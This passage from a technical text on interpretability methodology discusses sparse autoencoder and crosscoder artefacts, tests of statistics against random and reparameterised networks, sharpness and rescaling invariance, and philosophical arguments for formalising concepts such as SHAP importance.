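Work from late 2026 looks for remedies that need less computation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector instead of using a quick linear encoder. Its dictionaries are more consistent across seeds than those of existing autoencoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six measurements of a single run to predict which items are stable. Given one stable and one unstable item, the prediction ranks them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often they are active. In that study, about 64% of items were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were.

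A conclusion can be more stable than the autoencoder dictionary it is based on. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, and trained three autoencoders on each. Dictionary items matched between autoencoders had an average similarity of only about 0.35. But a summary of how the causal effects were localised changed little when the researchers retrained the physics networks. Each claim therefore needs its own check across seeds, with a statement of whether the seeds are the model's or the autoencoder's.

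### Features that the penalty creates

Retraining a tool with new seeds reveals its variance but not its bias, just as retraining a model does. If the training objective favours a false result, that result will recur with every seed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found such a bias in *crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that researchers train on two models at once, typically a base model and the chat assistant made from it. Each item has a single activation $a_j$ but two directions, one for each model:

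$$h^{\text{base}}\approx\sum_j a_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}\approx\sum_j a_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If the base direction of an item has shrunk to zero, researchers call the item *chat-only*. The natural reading is that chat training introduced the concept. But the original crosscoder also has an L1 penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_j a_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

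and it can produce chat-only items for concepts that both models have.

One way this happens is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has size $c$ in the base model and the item's activation is fixed at 1. A base direction of length $d$ adds $(c-d)^2$ to the reconstruction error and $\lambda d$ to the penalty. The total is lowest at $d=c-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a concept of size 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the same concept has size 0.15 in the base model, its direction there has length zero, so the item looks chat-only even though the base model has the concept too.

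The other way is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder learns two separate items, one chat-only and one base-only, instead of one shared item. A shared item with activation $a$ has a penalty of $\lambda a(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. The separate items have penalties of $\lambda a\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$ and $\lambda a\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert$, which add up to the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared item. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only items that pointed in exactly the same direction.

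To detect both problems, they measured how strongly each chat-only item's chat direction was present in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage would appear, and the part it reconstructed, where decoupling would appear.

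They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 items appeared to be chat-only, and most of them failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which puts no penalty on the length of a direction. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, so splitting a concept in two uses up two of those places instead of one. This crosscoder had far fewer chat-only items, but most of them passed. Among the 3,176 items that looked most chat-specific in each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK items passed, wherever the researchers set the threshold.

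Minder and colleagues also checked whether the items affected behaviour. They added the chat directions of selected items to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the items that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, the items that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest. Ranking the L1 items by the ratio test instead identified the effective ones.

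When Minder and colleagues used *all* the items, the two crosscoders closed almost exactly the same share of the gap, 78% near the start of a response, so comparing overall performance would not have revealed the problem. Comparing runs would not have revealed it either, because the same artefacts appeared in L1 crosscoders that another group had trained independently.

An item that passes the ratio test may not represent a new concept. Chat training could have taught the model a new concept or caused it to use an old one in new situations, and a crosscoder can't distinguish between the two.

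## Comparing a statistic with random and rewritten networks

We can test a statistic by computing it on networks where we already know how it should behave. If we replace the weights with random numbers, the network has learned nothing, so a statistic that supposedly reveals learned computation should change. We can also rewrite the weights without changing any output, in which case a statistic that supposedly describes the function the network computes should stay the same.

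### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the brain scan into 8,064 small volumes and tested each for a difference between viewing and rest, at a significance threshold of 0.001. Sixteen volumes passed, including several in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

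At that threshold, about eight of 8,064 unrelated volumes would pass on average. Neighbouring volumes also tend to pass together, because the analysis smooths the scan. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, nothing was significant, even at a threshold of 25%. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

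*Go Figure* argues that the salmon study's only message was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons, and that people misread it when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. But the study also shows how to check an analysis by running all of it on a subject that can't have the property in question.

Comparing a statistic with its value in a random network can reveal problems that a correction would miss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its own correlations in a random BERT the easy case, because a correction removes them. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

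### A p-value from random networks

*Dead Salmons* turns this into a formal test. Choose a statistic $T$ that is larger when the finding is stronger, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute its value $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network. Then build $B$ null models, repeat the analysis on each, and call the results $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

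Suppose a probe on the trained network is 70% accurate, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks are at least as accurate. Then $\hat p=4/101\approx0.04$. This calculation doesn't depend on the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

The test works because, if training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $B+1$ networks. The extra 1 counts the trained network. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no null model did as well. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages mistakenly omit it.

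With $B$ null models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. If a researcher tests 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction, a layer's result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 null models.

A less demanding option is to include the search in the statistic. If the researcher plans to report the best of the 12 layers, $T$ should be the best accuracy over all 12, in the trained network and in every null model. This also works when the options searched can't be counted, as in training a probe, as long as the researcher repeats the whole search on each null model.

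A null model can be random in different ways. *Dead Salmons* lists several, and they answer different questions:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Did training contribute to the result? |
| Word vectors kept, later layers random | Trained word vectors | Did the later layers add anything? |
| One block reset | All other trained layers | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
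| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model learned early | Did the result appear late in training? |
| Activations randomly rotated | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | Could the method do this well with meaningless labels? |

Some combinations of statistic and null model are useless. For example, suppose the statistic is a linear probe's accuracy and the null model rotates the activations. A retrained probe can undo the rotation, so it gets the same accuracy. Every null result then equals the observed one, and the p-value is 1 however much the network has learned.

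### Three probing experiments

*Dead Salmons* reports three tests of this kind, each with 100 null models.

*Film reviews.* The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained linear probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on BERT models with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average carries information about which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" are strong evidence of a negative review. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might have found it significant.

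For parts of speech, the probes labelled individual words in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. The null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. The gap at the last layer was still about 25 standard deviations, because random networks of the same design score almost alike. The word vectors also come from training,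 so this test only assesses the later layers.

In each case, the interesting quantity is the difference between the statistic's value on the trained model and its value on the null models. How far a probe's accuracy exceeds guessing reflects both what the model computed and what was already in its input.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) had earlier randomised the labels instead of the network. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

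They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, alongside an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
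| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe was 97.3% accurate, but it could memorise meaningless labels almost as well, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. The untrained network came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on the real task. The gap in selectivity was much wider, because individual words were harder to identify from the second layer.

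Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn the answer, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task also depends on the activations. The table shows this too, since the same kind of linear probe scored from 65.2% to 75.7% on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels are too unlike language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's label.

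### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In most of the random versions, each weight matrix had the same mean and variance as in the trained model.

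They scored the automatic descriptions of 100 items from each dictionary by having a language model use each description to judge whether marked words in a text had activated the item. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control version, in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, scored close to 0.5. For the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained versions. So the metric can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones, but a high score alone is not evidence that the dictionary contains learned concepts.

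Heap and colleagues did find a statistic that behaved differently. For each item, let $p_t$ be the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

An item that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was usually lower, and the items didn't become more complex in later layers. Most of their items responded to one or a few specific tokens, so they were easy to describe accurately. Entropy doesn't directly measure abstraction, because an item that responds to unrelated words would also have high entropy.

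The choice of null model also mattered here. The models with matched weight sizes resembled the trained models more closely than the Pythia models did at their real starting weights. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the scale of the weights. If so, a comparison with the real starting weights could show a difference unrelated to concepts.

### What random networks inherit from their input

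It would be wrong to conclude that autoencoders simply invent patterns in random networks. A random network can preserve real structure from its input. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary $D$, so $x=Dz$ and most entries of $z$ are zero. If we multiply $x$ by a random matrix $W$, we get

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ hasn't. An autoencoder that recovers $z$ from the output has therefore found something true about the input.

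This argument is exact only for a single matrix. Heap and colleagues simulated a small non-linear network and found that random weights might also create sparse structure. When they fed in Gaussian noise, the outputs were almost as easy to describe with a few dictionary items as when the inputs were sparse. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

If the structure comes from the input, the autoencoder's description is correct, but we can't attribute the structure to training. A researcher who wants to show that a model has developed a concept therefore needs a case where the input doesn't already provide it. Chess may be such a case, because a concept like a knight fork involves several pieces and their positions, and no single symbol in the record of a game corresponds to it. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful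 structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the standard metrics show that an autoencoder has learned the right dictionary. It randomises parts of the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model.

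The first experiments used artificial data, where the right dictionary is known. Each data point had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The autoencoders also had 3,200 dictionary items and used about 20 at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular types explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

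In real models, some directions are active far more often than others. When the artificial data shared this property, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An autoencoder can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the directions because the most frequent 8% account for about 55% of all activity in this set-up.

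On real activations nobody knows the right dictionary, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random dictionary directions that never change.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights for detecting items, and learns only the activation threshold and the dictionary directions.

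These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Single-item probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

*Single-item probing* measures how well the most relevant item predicts a label, such as the topic of a news story. Guessing scores 0.5. *Causal editing* tests whether changing some items can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. The soft-frozen version also did well on automatic descriptions, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version.

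Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses whichever restricted version scores best on each metric, and no single version matches the trained one on all of them. Across two language models and three layers, their significance tests favoured full training in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

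The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the starting one, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. These scores are still high enough to support the weaker conclusion that an autoencoder can do fairly well on these metrics with mostly random directions.

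Another weakness of the causal-editing score is that it averages success in changing the target fact with success in leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it averages 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet scored 0.485 for causal editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527, which might look like moderate success without that comparison.

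Partly trained autoencoders provide another comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) saves copies of autoencoders at many points during training and runs a standard set of metrics on each saved copy, because a metric that gets worse as the autoencoder trains is faulty.

### What passing the check leaves open

Randomisation became a common test in interpretability through work on *saliency maps*, which display the attribution score of every pixel as an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the layers of trained image classifiers one after another, starting from the output. The gradient map changed, but maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output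 of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge by eye. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the map still shows the outline of a bright object.

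Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted the handwritten digit in a picture, although the digit's shape was no longer related to the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the correct object for the trained models and looked different for a random model, so the method passed. When a picture contains only one object, good and bad maps may both highlight it.

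*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that even maps made of random noise score well on this check, because they change whenever anything changes. The check can rule out a statistic that ignores training, but passing it doesn't show that a statistic describes what the network learned.

A statistic can differ reliably between trained and random networks without measuring an intuitive concept such as belief. For example, training often makes weights larger, so the average size of the weights would often differ in this way. To test for something more specific, we need a null model trained in the same way but without the content in question. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brain activity, uses random models to test whether training adds anything. Its main question is about the content of training,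 so it also compares models trained on simple stories with models trained by the same procedure on computer code.

A probe could also beat every null model in the table and still detect something that later layers don't use, such as the starts of phrases in BERT.

### One function, two sets of weights

The other check changes the weights and keeps the function. Take a network with two weights,

$$f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x).$$

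If we multiply $w_1$ by 10 and divide $w_2$ by 10, the output stays the same for every $x$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ therefore define the same function. Now suppose we measure the squared error at $x=1$ for some target $y$:

$$L=(w_2w_1-y)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w_2^2}=2w_1^2.$$

The second derivative is the curvature of the error as $w_2$ changes. It rises from 2 to 200.

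| Statistic at $x=1$ | Weights $(1,1)$ | Weights $(10,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative of the output with respect to $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in $w_2$ | 2 | 200 |
| Curvature in $w_1$ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| $w_2^2$ times the curvature in $w_2$ | 2 | 2 |

The output and its derivative depend only on the function, while the two curvatures and the sum of squares also depend on how we write it. The last row doesn't change, because it measures the effect of changing $w_2$ by a given *percentage*.

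Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, also leaves its function unchanged. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used both untrained and reordered networks as checks in experiments where the language model Claude tried to identify a network's task from its weights. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it was relying on its expectations instead of the weights. If its answer changed after a reordering, the answer depended on the arbitrary order of the units. The reordering test was nearly trivial for Claude, so passing it was weak evidence.

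A statistic can also stay the same when the function *does* change. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) reorders the weights that lead out of a network's last hidden units without reordering the units themselves. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2).$$

The network's output weights are 1 and −1. Swapping them flips the sign of every output but doesn't change the set of weight values, their average size or the matrix's singular values. We therefore can't use any of these statistics to tell whether the network's output is positive or negative.

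### Sharpness and generalisation

The curvature example matters because of a popular hypothesis that *flat* solutions generalise better to new data than *sharp* ones. A solution is flat if the trained network's error stays low when its weights change a little, and sharp if the error rises steeply.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argue that most definitions of flatness can't support this explanation. For networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, they construct equivalent networks that are as sharp as they like. In the toy network, the weights $(a,1/a)$ give a curvature of $2a^2$ in $w_2$, so we can make the curvature as large as we want by increasing $a$, without changing any prediction.

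Sharpness fails the shared-value test for generalisation. If one network does well on new data and another does badly, we can rescale the flatter one until their sharpness is equal, and their test errors will still differ.

One response is to define sharpness so that rescaling has no effect, as in the last row of the table. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes two earlier proposals. One measures sharpness with a quantity from information geometry. The other shows that sharpness stays the same when we rewrite the network, provided we state how we measure distances between weights and convert those distances correctly.

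Invariance alone doesn't make a statistic useful, since a rule that always returns zero is invariant. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that invariant measures differ in how well they track generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats this invariance as desirable but not required, partly because rescaling is only one of many ways to rewrite a large network.

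We can also combine sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies an idealised learner that keeps training error, sharpness and weight size all low. The theory has to balance the last two, and simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. In the toy network, such a learner would prefer $(1,1)$ to $(10,0.1)$, which has a higher total curvature and larger weights. We can also get a statistic of the function by taking the lowest total curvature over all pairs of weights that compute it, which here is 4, at $(1,1)$.

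### When a statistic should depend on the weights

The answers to some questions depend on the weights, even when the function is the same. Suppose we train the toy network by gradient descent with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1. Near $(1,1)$, each step shrinks a small error to about 60% of its size. Near $(10,0.1)$, a step can make it about 19 times as large. Curvature correctly predicts this difference, but an invariant measure could not, because it would have the same value at both points.

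The two versions also differ in how much damage to the weights affects their output. If rounding changes $w_2$ by 0.04, the output at $x=1$ changes by 0.04 in one version and by 0.4 in the other. An engineer storing the weights with less precision needs to know which version they have.

Sharpness may also be useful for predicting generalisation among networks that people train. Dinh and colleagues deliberately rewrote their networks, whereas training doesn't choose at random among weights that compute the same function. Methods that search for flat solutions have improved results on many architectures and datasets. This supports using sharpness to guide training, but the improvement may come from how the search changes the function, so it doesn't make sharpness a property of the function.

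We also need weight-dependent statistics to answer questions about mechanisms. For example, a network with two redundant pathways can compute the same function as a network with one, and a method for finding circuits should distinguish them. But reordering the neurons shouldn't change its answer.

### Cosine similarity and rotated activations

Recommendation systems often represent each user by a vector $u$ and each film by a vector $v$, and predict the user's rating as $u\cdot v$. People use the cosine similarity of two film vectors to measure how alike the films are. If two films have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, their cosine similarity is 0.

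Now multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10. All the predicted ratings stay the same. But the film vectors are now $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and their similarity is

$$\frac{100-1}{100+1}\approx0.98.$$

If we divide the film coordinate by 10 instead, and multiply the user coordinate by 10, the similarity is about −0.98. So we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the films are similar, unrelated or opposite by this measure. Steck and colleagues described this problem in 2024. Training details, such as a penalty on large vectors, may determine which version the model learns, but then the similarity partly reflects those details.

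Rotations are less harmful because they can leave the network's output unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations are $(1,0)$ for French text and $(0,1)$ for German. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, the output stays the same. The activations are now about $(0.71,0.71)$ for French and $(-0.71,0.71)$ for German. The second neuron, which used to respond only to German, now responds equally to both languages.

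The claim "this neuron detects German" is true of only one version. The claim "some direction separates French from German" is true of both, and a linear probe is equally accurate on both. Cosine similarity between activations doesn't change either. (This works when the next operation is a matrix multiplication. If it is $\max(0,\cdot)$ applied to each neuron, the rotation would usually change the function, so there is a reason to look at individual neurons.)

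*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes *centered kernel alignment*, which measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. The statistic is designed so that rotating all the activations of one network doesn't change it. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it either, but stretching them in only some directions can.

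In measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent quantities, a statement about measurements is *meaningful* only if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful in this sense, because it is true if the temperatures are given as 20°C and 10°C but false if the same temperatures are given as 68°F and 50°F. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" is meaningful, because changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both rises by the same factor.

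Which rewritings of a neural network we permit depends on the question. If the question is about the network's predictions, we can permit every rewriting that preserves the function, and the curvature in $w_2$ becomes meaningless. Rescaling isn't permitted when the question is about the next step of training, because that step depends on the actual weights. Someone who reports a similarity of 0.98 between two concepts should therefore be able to say which rewritings leave that number unchanged, and why the ones that change it are irrelevant to their question.

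## Arguments that a statistic captures an intuitive concept

We can rule out some measures of importance by checking which rewritings of a network change them. But a statistic can pass every such check and still not measure importance. To show that a statistic measures importance, we need an argument about both the formula and what people mean by "importance".

### Why there is no proof

A proof starts from definitions. The statement "a feature's SHAP score is its importance" can't be proved because "importance" has no definition. We could define importance as the SHAP score, which would make the statement trivially true, but people could still ask whether that definition matches what they meant. Any other definition raises the same question. Bordt and colleagues conclude that nobody can strictly prove that a statistic formalises an intuitive concept, although some arguments come close.

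The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the task *explication*: replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves people better. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he judged a replacement by four criteria:

- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it allows people to state many general laws or theorems.
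- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other criteria allow.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish". In everyday speech the word once covered whales, but the zoologists' concept excludes them. The new concept differs from the old one but is more fruitful, because the animals it covers have much more in common. Carnap judged an explication as more or less satisfactory rather than true or false, so one case where a formal concept departs from ordinary usage doesn't refute it.

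SHAP is exact and fairly simple. Its similarity to the intuitive concept is harder to establish, because a feature can score zero even when small changes to it would change the output a lot. SHAP's fruitfulness is also in doubt, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that using SHAP scores to predict how a model responds to such changes was little better than guessing.

### Convergence

In the 1930s, several mathematicians wanted a precise definition of what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions, and Kurt Gödel used systems of equations. The three definitions look very different, but they turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

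Bordt and colleagues call this an *argument by convergence*. If each definition mostly reflected its inventor's habits, we would expect the definitions to disagree somewhere.

The argument fails if all the attempts share a mistake. For example, the *primitive recursive* functions can be defined by a simple kind of equation, or as the functions that a program can compute if it must fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. These two definitions agree, but both leave out Ackermann's function, which anyone with enough paper can calculate by following three short rules. Turing therefore went beyond agreement and analysed what a human clerk can do with pencil and paper, which gave a reason to think that his definition left nothing out.

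### Derivation

In an *argument by derivation*, we list the properties that any acceptable formalisation should have and prove that only one formalism has them all. The physicist Richard Cox did this for degrees of belief in 1946. He assumed that a degree of belief is a real number and that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A. He also assumed that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in B and on belief in A given B:

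$$b(A\wedge B)=G\big(b(A\mid B),\,b(B)\big).$$

We can build up "A and B and C" by joining A to "B and C" or by joining "A and B" to C. Both routes have to give the same result, so

$$G(x,G(y,z))=G(G(x,y),z).$$

If $G$ is smooth enough, this equation implies that $G$ is ordinary multiplication once $b$ is suitably rescaled. The assumption about "not A" then implies that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. Anyone who accepts Cox's assumptions must therefore accept the laws of probability, up to a change of scale.

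People can still reject an assumption. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another has never seen the coin. Both might give heads a probability of 0.5, although their states of belief seem different. For this reason, some theories represent belief by a range of numbers instead of a single number. Cox's result also depends on technical conditions. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example that satisfies Cox's main assumptions but that no rescaling can turn into probabilities.

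### Replacement and consequences

Bordt and colleagues mention two further strategies. In an *argument by replacement*, we replace a vague concept with something easier to measure, then reason about the replacement. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti replaced degrees of belief with betting prices. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Bookmakers call such a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. A person who will both buy and sell at their stated prices can avoid it only if the prices satisfy the laws of probability. This conclusion extends to beliefs only if prices reflect beliefs, and someone who hates risk may refuse a bet that they think is fair.

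An *argument by consequences* justifies a definition by what people can do with it. Claude Shannon derived his formula for entropy from a short list of requirements in 1948, but he thought its real justification lay in its implications. Suppose a source sends four symbols with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use an average of exactly 1.75 binary digits per symbol. No binary code that people can decode without error has a lower average. But this doesn't show that entropy captures everything people mean by "information". A page of random letters has a higher entropy than a page of a medical textbook, although most readers would call the textbook more informative.

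### Shapley's axioms

SHAP's defenders have an argument by derivation. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group of players $S$ can earn, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. Shapley asked for a rule that gives each player a score $\phi_i$ and satisfies four axioms:

1. *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the payoff of the whole group.
2. *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
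3. *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group scores zero.
4. *Additivity*: if we add two games together, each player's scores add up too.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all these conditions. The rule, which SHAP uses, averages what a player adds over every order in which the players could arrive.

The uniqueness proof is short for two players. Let player 1 earn $a$ alone, player 2 earn $b$ alone, and both together earn $c$. We can write this as the sum of three simpler games:

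- Only player 1 matters, and earns $a$. By the dummy axiom player 2 scores 0, so by efficiency player 1 scores $a$.
- Only player 2 matters, and earns $b$. By the same reasoning player 2 scores $b$.
- The remaining $c-a-b$ appears only when both are present. By symmetry and efficiency, each scores half of it.

Additivity then gives $\phi_1=a+\tfrac12(c-a-b)$. For the function $x_1(1+x_2)$ with independent features, $a=4$, $b=2$ and $c=8$, so the score is 5, as found earlier. The proof for $d$ players works the same way, using $2^d-1$ simple games.

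Each axiom is open to dispute as a claim about importance. The *Banzhaf value*, also from game theory, gives up efficiency and weights all groups equally. Suppose the output is 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule gives each feature ⅓. A feature makes a difference in only one of the four possible combinations of the other two, so its Banzhaf value is ¼, and the three values add up to ¾ instead of 1. Efficiency is a natural requirement for business partners dividing a profit, but it's less obviously part of what "important" means. For example, a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, but we don't usually expect their importance to add up to a fixed total.

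### One model, different scores

Someone who accepts all four axioms still has to choose $v$. Lundberg and Lee proved their own uniqueness theorem for SHAP, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the theorem takes $v$ as given. A model needs a value for every input, so choosing $v$ involves deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

Suppose a model computes $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both are 1 in the input we want to explain, and the baseline is 0.

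In interventional SHAP, an absent feature takes its baseline value whatever the other feature's value is. So $v(\{1\})=f(1,0)=1$, $v(\{2\})=f(0,1)=0$, and the output with both features present is 1, which gives scores of $(1,0)$.

In observational SHAP, we infer the absent feature from the one we know. If we know that $x_2=1$, we can infer that $x_1=1$, so $v(\{2\})$ is now 1. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the scores are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

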